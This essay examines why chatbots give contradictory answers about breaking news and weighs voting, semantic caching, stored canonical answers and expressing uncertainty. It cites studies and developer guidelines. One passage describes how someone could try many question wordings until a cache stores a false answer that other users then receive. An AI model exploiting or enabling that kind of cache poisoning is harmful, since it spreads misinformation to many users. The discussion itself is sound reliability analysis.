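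Suppose the early reports about videos like this one point to the correct verdict 70% of the time, and each run of the chatbot interprets them as an ideal observer would 90% of the time. A single answer is then right 66% of the time. The binomial formula gives 78% for a majority vote of five answers, but the actual figure is just under 70%, and more votes can't raise it above 70%. If real and fake videos are equally common, even a thousand identical verdicts leave a 30% chance that the verdict is false.

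*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the proportion of right votes varies when votes are correlated. It implies that *k* votes vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two votes. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to ten language models that judged other models' answers. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies.

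Polling several chatbots may help less than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found much less overlap on a stricter measure. When one model gave the same wrong answer to a question in all of its samples, a second model from another company repeated that error just as consistently on only 9.6% of those questions. The questions had no answer options, so there was no tempting wrong option to draw both models. They also tested what the models had learned in training, whereas during a breaking event, chatbots from different companies may all read the same false report.

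### One set of pages or several searches

A system can search once and sample five answers from the same pages, or run five separate searches and take one answer from each. For a given fake video, 60% of searches might find pages that lead the model to answer "fake" 90% of the time, while the other 40% find pages that lead it to do so only 20% of the time. A single answer would then be right 62% of the time.

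The majority of five answers from one search is still right only 62% of the time. Voting makes the right answer nearly certain after a good search and the wrong one nearly certain after a bad search, and these effects cancel out. The correlation between answers, *ρ*, is about 0.5 here, so five answers count as only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of answers can count as more than two. The majority across five separate searches is right 72% of the time if the searches are independent, but they won't be if most of the sites are copying one agency's report.

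Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested voting among answers from separate live web searches. Three models each answered 150 hard factual questions eight times. Voting raised accuracy from 27% to 33% for the weakest model, from 40% to 47% for the middle one, and from 50% to 61% for the strongest.

The vote also discarded many right answers. At least one of the weakest model's eight searches found the right answer 59% of the time, nearly twice as often as the vote returned it. Choosing the answer in which the model reported most confidence raised accuracy to 51%, and having the model inspect the records of all eight searches raised it to 56%. Confidence was much more useful here than in Althoubi's tests, perhaps because failing to find the right page is a good reason for a model to report low confidence. But these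 questions had settled answers that were already on the web, whereas in the first hour of an event the right answer may not be there yet.

Choosing different documents from the same pool seems to add little. In *CQC-RAG*, Sun, Liu and Shao (2026) reworded each question several times and used each version to pick the most relevant documents from one fixed pool. When they instead sampled answers repeatedly from a single selection of documents, the share of exactly correct answers fell by only about half a percentage point on two sets of questions. Replacing the majority vote made more difference. A system that gave priority to answers a second model accepted under every wording got 32.9% of the harder questions right, compared with 27.0% for a majority vote.

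*Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system bases each answer on a different subset of the retrieved documents. If one of ten retrieved pages is false and each answer uses three pages chosen at random, the false page can affect only about 30% of the answers. The method wouldn't help if all ten pages repeated the same error.

### A fresh vote for each user, or one vote for everyone

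A chatbot could generate several answers and take the majority each time someone asks, or do this once and give everyone the result. The table compares these options for 10,000 users who ask about a fake video, assuming each generated answer independently has a 31% chance of calling it real.

| Method | Users who get the false answer | Chance that two users get opposite answers | Answers generated |
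|---|---|---|---|
| One answer each | About 3,100 | 43% | 10,000 |
| Fresh vote of five for each user | About 1,770 | 29% | 50,000 |
| One vote of five for everyone | None (82% chance) or all 10,000 (18% chance) | 0% | 5 |
| One vote of 101 for everyone | Almost certainly none | 0% | 101 |

Taking a new majority vote each time the question is asked would still leave a good deal of disagreement. Using 21 answers per vote would reduce it to about 6%, but 10,000 votes would then take 210,000 answers.

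Giving everyone the result of one five-answer vote misleads as many people on average as holding a new vote for each person, because the shared vote is no more accurate. Sharing removes the disagreement and makes it practical for the company to include many more answers in the vote, although it has to store the winning answer. A larger vote returns the chatbot's most common answer more reliably, even when that answer is false.

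### What voting costs

Generating five answers for each of 10,000 users and taking the majority requires 40,000 more answers than giving each user one. The extra cost depends on whether each answer needs its own search. If the model reads 10,000 tokens of web pages and writes 1,000 tokens for each answer, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, a single answer costs as much as reading 15,000 tokens.

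If five answers use the same set of pages, the server can process those pages once, and the total is equivalent to 35,000 tokens, or 2.3 times the cost of one answer. Five separate searches bring the total to 75,000 tokens, or five times the cost, plus any search fees. Using the same pages is cheaper, but it makes the answers' errors more closely correlated.

The simplest way to generate fewer answers is to stop once the result can't change. In a vote of five with two possible answers, that is when one of them has three votes. If the answer shares are 69% and 31%, the software generates 3.9 answers per user on average, which cuts the total for 10,000 users from 50,000 to about 39,000 without changing any result.

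Other rules stop when the result is merely unlikely to change. Adaptive-Consistency, which *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) describes, uses the votes so far to estimate whether the leading answer is really the most common. With two possible answers, no prior information and a 95% threshold, this kind of rule would stop after four identical answers. Loo cites up to 7.9 times fewer samples, with less than 0.1% lost in accuracy. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer. It cut the average number of samples from 16 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote's accuracy.

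*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists several alternatives. One stops generating answers once the last several all agree. Another divides a fixed number of answers among many questions, so a chatbot could generate one or two about the capital of France and 20 about a disputed video. Many of these methods require the chatbot to generate answers one after another, so the user waits longer than if the server generated them all at once.

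*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes rules for when to stop sampling that can guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the winning answer is the model's most common one, but not that it is true. A chatbot can at least express doubt when its samples disagree, but Tan and colleagues found errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples, and these didn't become rarer in larger models. When a model repeats an error that consistently, a stopping rule would return the false answer after fewer samples than it would need if the model's answers varied.

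## Would giving everyone one stored answer solve it?

A chatbot that gave everyone the same stored answer, or canonical answer, couldn't contradict itself. During a breaking event, though, it would have to recognise every wording of the question and replace the answer as soon as the facts changed. Published systems do both imperfectly. The stored answer could also be wrong, so accuracy depends heavily on who checks it and how quickly they can correct it.

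### Reusing computation and reusing answers

Prompt caching saves computation but doesn't store answers. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the system keeps the intermediate numbers a model calculated while reading the start of a prompt, such as a company's standing instructions. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the model can load those numbers instead of calculating them again. It then reads the rest of the prompt and generates a new response, so two users can still get opposite answers.

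Answer caching reuses the finished text. The simplest version returns a stored answer only if the new question matches an old one exactly, so it would treat "Is this video real?" and "Is the video real?" as unrelated. A semantic cache matches questions by meaning instead:

1. An embedding model turns the new question into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Questions with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
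2. The software finds the stored question whose vector is closest.
3. It compares the similarity of the two vectors with a threshold.
4. If the similarity is above the threshold, the user gets the stored answer (a hit). If not, the chatbot generates a new answer (a miss) and stores it.

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors **u** and **v**:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

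The cosine similarity of two questions is 1 when the vectors representing them point in the same direction. With a threshold of 0.9, the chatbot returns the stored answer to a question that scores 0.93 against "Is the airport video real?" and writes a new answer to one that scores 0.88.

A similarity threshold that suits one embedding model can fail completely with another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) found that random pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 with one embedding model and about 0.7 with another. With the second model, the first model's threshold of 0.55 counted every question as a match.

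If the threshold is too strict, the cache stores several answers to the same question, and they may conflict. Suppose users' wordings fall into five equally common groups, and the cache stores one randomly sampled answer for each group. If 31% of sampled answers call a fake video real, two random users get opposite answers 34% of the time, compared with 43% without the cache.

### How often do these caches reuse the wrong answer?

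Researchers often compare new systems with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. *InstCache* (2024) describes a test of GPTCache on real English-language conversations with ChatGPT. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, GPTCache reused an answer for 22.0% of requests, and a language model judged 30% of those matches wrong. At 0.95, it reused an answer for 17.7%, and the model judged 34% wrong. For every 100 requests, the stricter threshold removed about 3.7 correct matches and 0.6 wrong ones. One of the wrong matches paired a request for the latest news of February 2024 with an earlier request for world news "as of 2024".

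Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested GPTCache against their own system, *MeanCache*, on 700 questions that had no true match in the store. GPTCache wrongly reused an answer for 233 of them (33%) and MeanCache for 89 (13%). MeanCache keeps a separate store on each user's device, so it could make one person's answers more consistent but wouldn't stop two people from getting contradictory ones.

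A cache can reuse stored answers often even when few of those answers are usable. Kulkarni and colleagues used a loose matching threshold to test how caches should choose which entries to delete. In two collections of questions, the caches reused answers 51–60% of the time, but a small language model judged only 2–4% of a sample of those matches usable.

A newer system, vCache, lets its operator limit the share of questions that get a wrong reused answer. It learns a separate rule for each stored answer by comparing that answer with fresh ones. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) compares vCache with GPTCache and the authors' own system, Surplus, on five streams of requests, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The table shows hit rates at the 1% limit, except for GPTCache, which uses a fixed threshold of 0.97 regardless of the limit.

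| System | Hit rate on chatbot prompts | Hit rate on web searches | Tests in which errors stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 66% | 23% | 9 of 15 |
| vCache | 16% | 3% | 14 of 15 |
| Surplus | 26% | 7% | 15 of 15 |

In the worst case, GPTCache's errors reached about ten times the limit. The safer systems reused far fewer answers, so most users would still have got a newly generated one. Caches would presumably reuse answers more often during a breaking event, when thousands of people ask about the same thing.

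vCache's error limit is a percentage of all questions, not just those that get a reused answer. If vCache reached its 1% limit on the web searches, more than a quarter of its reused answers would be wrong. In practice, it made only 12–55% of the errors the limit allowed.

These caches could also fail on the questions where the chatbot contradicts itself most. They check a stored answer by comparing it with a fresh one. If the cache has stored "fake" and 31% of fresh answers are "real", the stored answer will seem wrong 31% of the time, and a system with a 1% error limit should reject it. That is sensible for saving money without changing what users get, but it excludes the questions that most need a stored answer to prevent contradictions.

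Agreement with the model isn't evidence of truth either. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a test of a vCache-style system with a model that was right only 8–38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were false, because the cache had preserved the model's mistakes.

### Questions that look the same but aren't

Two questions can differ by one word and need opposite answers. If a gunman has wounded a government minister, the answer to "Was the minister shot?" is yes, but the answer to "Was the minister killed?" is no. An embedding model may represent the two questions very similarly because both concern the same attack. If the cache then reuses the first answer for the second question, the chatbot could wrongly tell everyone who asks it that the minister is dead.

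One safeguard is to compare the names in the two questions. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) tested this on 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, such as the prices of the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro. Similarity alone would have accepted all 20 pairs, and the name check blocked 15. The check wouldn't help with the questions about the minister, because both name the same person.

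A language model can compare the questions more carefully. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the stored answer would work for the new question in each of 100 borderline pairs. It agreed with human judges on 99. But the check takes time, so their system runs it in the background, and only later users benefit.

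People can also use the same words to ask different questions, as when they post "@grok is this true?" under different posts. Gill and colleagues tested this with follow-ups such as "Change the color to red", which means one thing after a request to draw a line and another after a request to draw a circle. GPTCache gave old answers to 54 of 100 new questions that all needed fresh ones. MeanCache, which also compares the earlier conversation, did so for three. On X, a cache would have to match the post and any image or video, as well as the wording of the question.

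### Answers that go out of date

Suppose 10,000 people an hour ask about a death toll, and the chatbot stores each answer for 30 minutes. If officials revise the toll just after the chatbot stores an answer, up to 5,000 people will get the old figure. If the revision comes at a random moment in those 30 minutes, the average is 2,500. A shorter expiry time would reduce these numbers and take fairly little extra computing.

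| Answer expires after | Most people who could get the old figure | Answers generated per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,000 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | about 830 | 12 |
| 1 minute | about 170 | 60 |
| No stored answer | 0, if search results are up to date | 10,000 |

Mansoor and colleagues estimated how long answers to different kinds of question stay current. They collected web pages for about 8,000 questions and fetched them again after an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. From the changes, they estimated a half-life for each kind of question, the time after which a page has a 50% chance of having changed. It was 16 days for slow-changing facts, 15 hours for ordinary news and financial facts, and 3 hours for live scores and prices. For traffic, weather and live streams, they assumed 30 seconds and never stored answers.

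Their rule treats answers as going out of date somewhat faster than single pages. For an answer of age *t* and a half-life of *h*, the estimated chance that it is out of date is

$$P = 1 - 2^{-1.5\,t/h}$$

The system reuses an answer only if *P* is at most 10%, so the answer can be no older than about a tenth of the half-life. The limit is about 90 minutes for ordinary news and 18 minutes for live scores. If the death toll in a disaster had a half-life of one hour, the limit would be six minutes.

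In a simulation with day-old pages, 3.3% of the results reused under this rule came from pages that had since changed, compared with 14.9% under a simpler cache with fixed expiry times. A version that learned from more features of each question lowered this to 0.1%, but it worked much worse on other sets of questions. A language model judged that only about a third of the changes would have made the answer wrong, so all three figures overstate the share of false answers.

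A half-life also assumes that facts change at a steady average rate. Breaking news can go unchanged for two hours and then change completely in one press conference. The system therefore needs invalidation, which means deleting a stored answer when new evidence arrives, even if the answer hasn't expired.

Checking the pages behind a stored answer for changes isn't enough. In a small test by Mansoor and colleagues, only 11% of web servers sent the standard reply that confirms a page hasn't changed. More importantly, the new report may be on a page the chatbot has never read. A company could instead repeat the search every minute during a major event and delete the stored answer when a relevant new report appears.

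### Replacing an answer without bringing back the contradictions

Replacing the stored answer frequently can bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose a chatbot replaces its stored verdict on a fake video with a newly sampled one every minute, and 31% of sampled verdicts are "real". The verdict would then switch about 25 times an hour, even if no news came out. Two people would get the same verdict if they asked in the same minute, but otherwise they would get opposite verdicts 43% of the time.

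Taking a majority vote each time the stored answer is replaced would mostly prevent this. A vote of 101 answers every minute requires 6,060 answers an hour, which is fewer than generating a separate answer for each of 10,000 users. If the model is almost evenly split, the majority could still keep changing. To avoid that, the software could keep the existing verdict until the search finds new evidence, and record which report prompted each change so that users can be told the real reason for it.

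As a compromise, Mansoor and colleagues' system can keep the list of source pages from an answer that is too old to reuse, fetch the latest versions of those pages and write a new answer. This would reduce contradictions caused by different searches and keep the answer more current, but random sampling could still produce different verdicts from the same pages.

Replacing a stored answer doesn't help the people who have already read it. A company could number each version and record which conversations received it. If it found an error after 30 minutes, it could then add the same correction to up to 5,000 chats. It still couldn't reach people who had asked without logging in or had only seen a screenshot.

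### What happened with election questions

Elections are a useful test of human-approved answers because officials publish reliable information about how to vote. In early 2024, researchers and other workshop participants asked five models basic voting questions. They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to Fortune (2024).

Some companies were already referring people to other sources. That year, ChatGPT directed many people with questions about US voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials. In a test of Texas voting questions from the same period, published by Techyes, Gemini declined to answer and referred the user to Google Search. ChatGPT correctly listed the accepted forms of identification, but didn't explain the options for voters who had none of them until a second try. An approved answer would have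 given every voter those options the first time.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* listed reliable information about voting and results among the company's aims for the 2026 midterms. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters, though accuracy had improved. When it released the study, the organisation said the two tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

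For a study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's headline figure, a 90% failure rate, also counts bias and poor choice of sources, so it is a weaker measure of how often voters were misinformed.

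These results are poor evidence against approved answers, because the chatbots mostly did not use them. They do suggest that a policy of relying on official sources is hard to apply to every question it should cover.

Some election questions can't have one approved answer. The right reply to "Where do I vote?" depends on the voter's address, so the chatbot has to look up the polling place or link to an official tool. Other questions ask for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude about strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides but also advised voting for Karen Bass instead of Nithya Raman. If a company stored that reply and gave it to everyone who asked a similar question, the company would in effect be endorsing a candidate.

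Even for factual questions, vetted answers cover only a minority of requests. Singh and colleagues, who work at Apple, simulated a system that stored vetted answers to common past questions. A check that ran in the background raised the share of requests that got a vetted answer from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. The simulation assumed that the check never made a mistake. A store built from past questions would contain nothing about an event that began an hour ago, so someone would have to write the answer during the event.

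### Who writes the answer, and who can challenge it?

If the cache stores the first answer the chatbot generates, the first person to ask determines what everyone else gets. Someone could exploit this by trying many wordings of a question until the chatbot produced and stored a false answer, which other users could then receive. Taking a majority vote before storing an answer would make this harder, unless most of the available pages are false.

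Human approval puts a named person or organisation in charge of the stored answer. That approver is easy to choose for election procedures, because the state election office knows the rules and has the authority to announce them. Breaking events rarely have such a source. After an airstrike, the defence ministry may know what happened and have good reasons to lie. News organisations are more independent, but they may disagree in the first hours. If the AI company's own staff choose between them, the company is making an editorial decision for millions of people.

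Human approval also takes time. If the chatbot gets 10,000 questions an hour about a claim and an editor needs 20 minutes to check it, about 3,300 questions will come in before the answer is ready. The company would probably have to reserve this process for a few widely shared claims.

People named in an answer need a way to challenge it. The *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (May 2026), published by the office of US Representative Mike Lawler, asked what companies do when a candidate reports a factual error and how long a correction takes. It also asked them to label political answers with their sources and an indication of confidence.

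A stored answer would make such complaints easier to investigate. Suppose a chatbot falsely says in 5% of its replies that a candidate has withdrawn. The candidate would have to ask 14 times for an even chance of seeing the error. If the false claim were in a stored answer, asking once would reveal it, provided the cache recognised the question.

The company could also publish the stored answer with its sources, the time of the last update and all earlier versions. It should also state who approved the answer, where to send contrary evidence and how soon to expect a decision. Otherwise, people would depend on an answer they had no practical way to contest.

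### The danger of everyone sharing one error

If a stored answer contains an error, everyone who receives it gets the same error. Researchers have studied a similar danger in hiring, where many employers may rely on the same software, which is called algorithmic monoculture.

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a model in which two employers choose from the same applicants. An algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either employer could, so each has a reason to use it. Yet both can make worse hires on average than if each had relied on its own judgment. If the algorithm underrates a strong applicant, both employers are likely to pass that person over, whereas two separate assessments would give the applicant a second chance.

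The result applies only partly to news. Employers compete for applicants, but one person learning the truth about a video doesn't stop anyone else from learning it, so a more accurate shared answer leaves more people correctly informed on average. As in hiring, though, people lose a second chance when the shared answer is wrong, because someone who asks again or compares answers with a friend gets the same error.

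In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure outcome homogenization, which occurs when the same people get bad results from every system they deal with. Their measure divides the actual rate at which all the systems fail a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased shared failure.

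The same measure applies to two friends who ask one chatbot about a video. If each has an independent 31% chance of a false answer, both get one about 10% of the time. If the chatbot stores one sampled answer and gives it to both, they both get a false answer 31% of the time, about 3.2 times as often. Comparing their answers would then never reveal the error, though checking another chatbot or a news site might.

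The best reply to this objection is that a single published answer, like a newspaper headline, is easier to inspect and correct. One change would fix it for every later user. The community note on the fake airport video similarly gave Grok a public correction to cite.

How much harm a false stored answer does depends on how quickly someone finds the error. Suppose 10,000 people an hour ask about a fake video, and the company stores one sampled answer with a 31% chance of being false. Until someone corrects it, the stored answer misleads an average of 3,100 people an hour, the same as if each user got a separate answer. If people correct the shared error in 20 minutes, but scattered errors would have lasted three hours, the stored answer misleads about 1,030 people on average instead of 9,300. The company loses most of that advantage if it keeps the answer unpublished and ignores complaints.

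## What should a chatbot say while the facts are unsettled?

Before anyone has established whether a video is real, a chatbot can report what is confirmed, who confirmed it and when, and what is still disputed. Its answers to different people should then agree more often, because the available pages usually show whether anyone has verified the video, even when they don't show whether it is real. But fewer users will be told correctly whether the video is real, and a chatbot that stays this cautious after the facts are known is making a mistake.

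### From "real" and "fake" to "unconfirmed"

Suppose 10,000 people ask about a fake video of a bombed airport. The chatbot finds news reports of strikes in the area, two posts that present the video as real, and one that points out signs of AI generation. None of them shows where the footage came from. If the chatbot has to give a verdict, it might answer "fake" 69% of the time and "real" 31%.

The company could instead instruct the chatbot to report first whether a reliable source has verified the video. All the pages agree that none has, so the chatbot might answer "unconfirmed" 96% of the time and give a verdict despite the instruction the other 4%.

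| | Chatbot gives a verdict | Chatbot reports the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users told "fake" | 6,900 | 300 |
| Users told "real" | 3,100 | 100 |
| Users told "unconfirmed" | 0 | 9,600 |
| Chance that two users get opposite verdicts | 43% | 0.06% |

With the new instruction, 3,000 fewer people get a false answer, but 6,600 fewer get a true one. "Unconfirmed" may be enough for someone deciding whether to share the video, but it is less useful to a moderator deciding whether to remove it.

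The chatbot can make up for some of that loss by describing the evidence. It might write that as of 2:10 p.m. no news organisation or official had verified the video, that the army had confirmed strikes nearby without mentioning the airport, and that one analyst had pointed to smoke that moves unnaturally. A reader can check each statement and form a view.

These shares are invented, but a real chatbot can be this steady, as Grok's consistent replies about General Qaani showed.

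### Sources and times

If a chatbot gives the time and source of each claim, users can tell an update from a contradiction. Someone who compares a death toll of "four, according to the health ministry at 9 a.m." with "eleven, according to the health ministry at noon" can see that the second is newer and that both may be accurate.

The time a chatbot gives for a figure has to be the time of the evidence behind it. If it replies at noon using a page published at nine, it should give the time as nine, or the old figure will look current.

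Each source also has to support the claim it is cited for. Grok cited true reports of Iranian strikes as evidence that a fake video of collapsing buildings was genuine. Naming the news organisations made the answer look better supported than it was. Counting sources can also mislead, since five outlets that copied one agency's report provide only one piece of evidence.

Attribution can also make a chatbot look more consistent without leaving its users better informed. Suppose the ministry reports four deaths and a hospital reports eleven, and each run of the chatbot finds only one of the two reports. If each answer names its source, the answers no longer contradict each other, but users who skip the attribution will still believe different death tolls. The chatbot would do better to search for both figures and give them together.

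### Measuring the spread of answers

A company could decide when to hold back a verdict by sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. The method is meant to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might name the right one in some runs and a closely related one in others.

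The software samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised program checks. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share of answers in group *g*, then

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

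For shares of 69% and 31%, this is

$$H = -(0.69 \log_2 0.69 + 0.31 \log_2 0.31) \approx 0.37 + 0.52 = 0.89 \text{ bits}$$

When answers fall into two groups by meaning, their entropy is highest, at 1 bit, if the groups are equally common. A split of 99% to 1% gives only 0.08 bits, and the entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, with ten sampled answers per question. They scored it by how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats differences in wording as uncertainty. The scores were similar for small and large models, but all six date from 2023, so current models could give different results.

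News answers usually contain several claims, and the method can check each one separately. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, the software wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. How much those answers varied predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

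Grouping answers can go wrong when one is more precise than another. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in others. The software put these in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. Death tolls would cause the same problem, because "eleven people died" implies "at least four people died", but the reverse isn't true. The software would therefore count two compatible answers as a disagreement.

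Ten samples can also miss a real split. If the chatbot gives one answer 69% of the time and another 31% of the time, there is about a 2% chance that all ten samples will match.

The method's main weakness during a breaking event is that it can't detect an error that every run repeats. If the only available report gives a false death toll of four, all ten answers will be "four" and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Naming the source would still help, because readers who see "four, according to one local website" can tell that the evidence is thin.

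Entropy is also zero if all ten answers are "unconfirmed", even though nobody knows whether the video is real. To measure the model's uncertainty about the video itself, the software would have to make each sample answer "real" or "fake", then hide those answers from the user if they disagree.

### Can a model put its own uncertainty into words?

It would be easier if the model reported its own uncertainty in a single answer. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argued that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives. They measured the gap between the model's confidence in a claim and how decisively it worded the claim.

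In the 69% case, a flat "fake" expresses complete certainty, which overstates the model's confidence by 31 percentage points, and a flat "real" overstates it by 69. If readers take "probably fake" to mean a 70% chance, that wording is off by only one point. "It could equally be real or fake" understates the model's confidence by 19 points, so the measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little. Yona and colleagues found that the models of the time did poorly on this measure across several sets of factual questions.

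*SelfReflect* (2025) sets a harder test, in which a model has to summarise all the answers it might give and indicate which is most likely. A good summary would let a reader predict the model's other answers. The 20 models tested generally couldn't write such a summary unaided, but they did much better when given several of their own separately sampled answers to summarise. Sampling is therefore hard to avoid, and a chatbot that hedges after a single run may just be producing cautious-sounding words.

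Training may reduce the need for sampling. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers, added hedges to match how much those answers varied, and trained the model on the hedged answers. The model learned to hedge more faithfully without changing how often it gave each answer.

Such training would make the chatbot more honest, but some users would still get a different impression from others. For example, 69% of users might read "it's probably fake" and 31% might read "it may be real, but I doubt it". The two replies are compatible, but if the second group remembers only "it may be real", much of the original disagreement will return. A better reply would give everyone both possibilities in the same order.

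A hedge can faithfully describe a model's confidence and still mislead readers, because the model may be wrong. If 95% of runs repeat a false early report, a model that faithfully expresses its confidence will say the report is "almost certainly" true. *MetaFaith* (2025) therefore measures whether a model's words match its confidence separately from whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

### What developers ask of their models

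The leading companies' written guidance supports hedging in cases like these. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, listed rapidly changing circumstances among the causes of uncertainty. Its rule of thumb was that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Warnings matter more when the model is less certain or a mistake would be more harmful.

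It also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When to hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2. The table shows the average score of each kind of reply.

| Chance that the model's verdict is right | Confident verdict | Hedged verdict | No verdict |
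|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.10 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 69% | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 |

With these scores, the model should give no verdict when it is less than about 38% sure, a hedged one between 38% and 88%, and a confident one above that. If a confident wrong answer scored −10 because it could send someone towards an attack, the model should keep hedging until it was about 98% sure.

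It is hard to know the chance that the verdict is right. The share of sampled answers that agree with it is only a rough substitute, particularly in the first hour, when every run may rely on the same false report. The ranking also has no separate place for a reply that describes the evidence. For example, "Nobody has verified this video" gives no verdict on the video, but it can be a confident and correct answer about the state of the reporting.

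Expressing uncertainty was a guideline in that version, a kind of default that users could override without saying so, so someone who demanded a one-word answer might have got "yes" or "no". A stronger rule barred the model from withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, which arguably includes the fact that the evidence is split.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published an updated Model Spec, reorganised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious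 answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Because Claude usually can't verify who sent a message, the document also suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send that message and consider which way of responding would be best overall.

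The suggestion mainly concerns requests that some people could misuse, but it suits breaking news well. The people asking about an airport video may include a traveller, a journalist, someone with family nearby and someone looking for propaganda. When a chatbot samples its verdict, its policy is to tell 69% of them "fake" and 31% "real", without warning either group. Each reply looks reasonable by itself, but hardly anyone would choose that policy deliberately.

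Models don't always follow their developers' guidance. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against these guidelines and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's tests of how well models follow its Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. To test this for breaking news, a company would need to ask each question repeatedly, since one well-hedged reply doesn't show that the next user will get the same warning.

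### When hedging does harm

If a chatbot hedges every answer, its warnings don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 10% of its answers are wrong. If it hedges only a fifth of its answers, and 40% of the hedged answers are wrong, then 2.5% of the unhedged answers are wrong. The total number of errors is the same, but 80% of them are now in answers that carry a warning.

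A chatbot should stop hedging when good evidence arrives. In the airport case, a community note gave Grok a source to cite by 2:40 p.m. A chatbot that was still replying "unconfirmed" that evening would have been consistent, but it would have left people doubting something that others had already settled.

Hedging can also give a false claim equal standing with a true one. After the strike on the school in Minab, some X users claimed that it had never happened. "Reports of the strike are disputed" would have been literally true, but it would have rewarded people for inventing a dispute. In its constitution, Anthropic warns Claude against this kind of false balance. A chatbot would do better to say that an investigative reporter had matched the building in the video to a location in Minab, and that the people denying the strike had offered no comparable evidence.

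Someone still has to decide which sources count, just as they would for a stored answer. If a defence ministry may be lying, the chatbot can at least name the ministry and state its interest in the matter, so that readers can discount its account.

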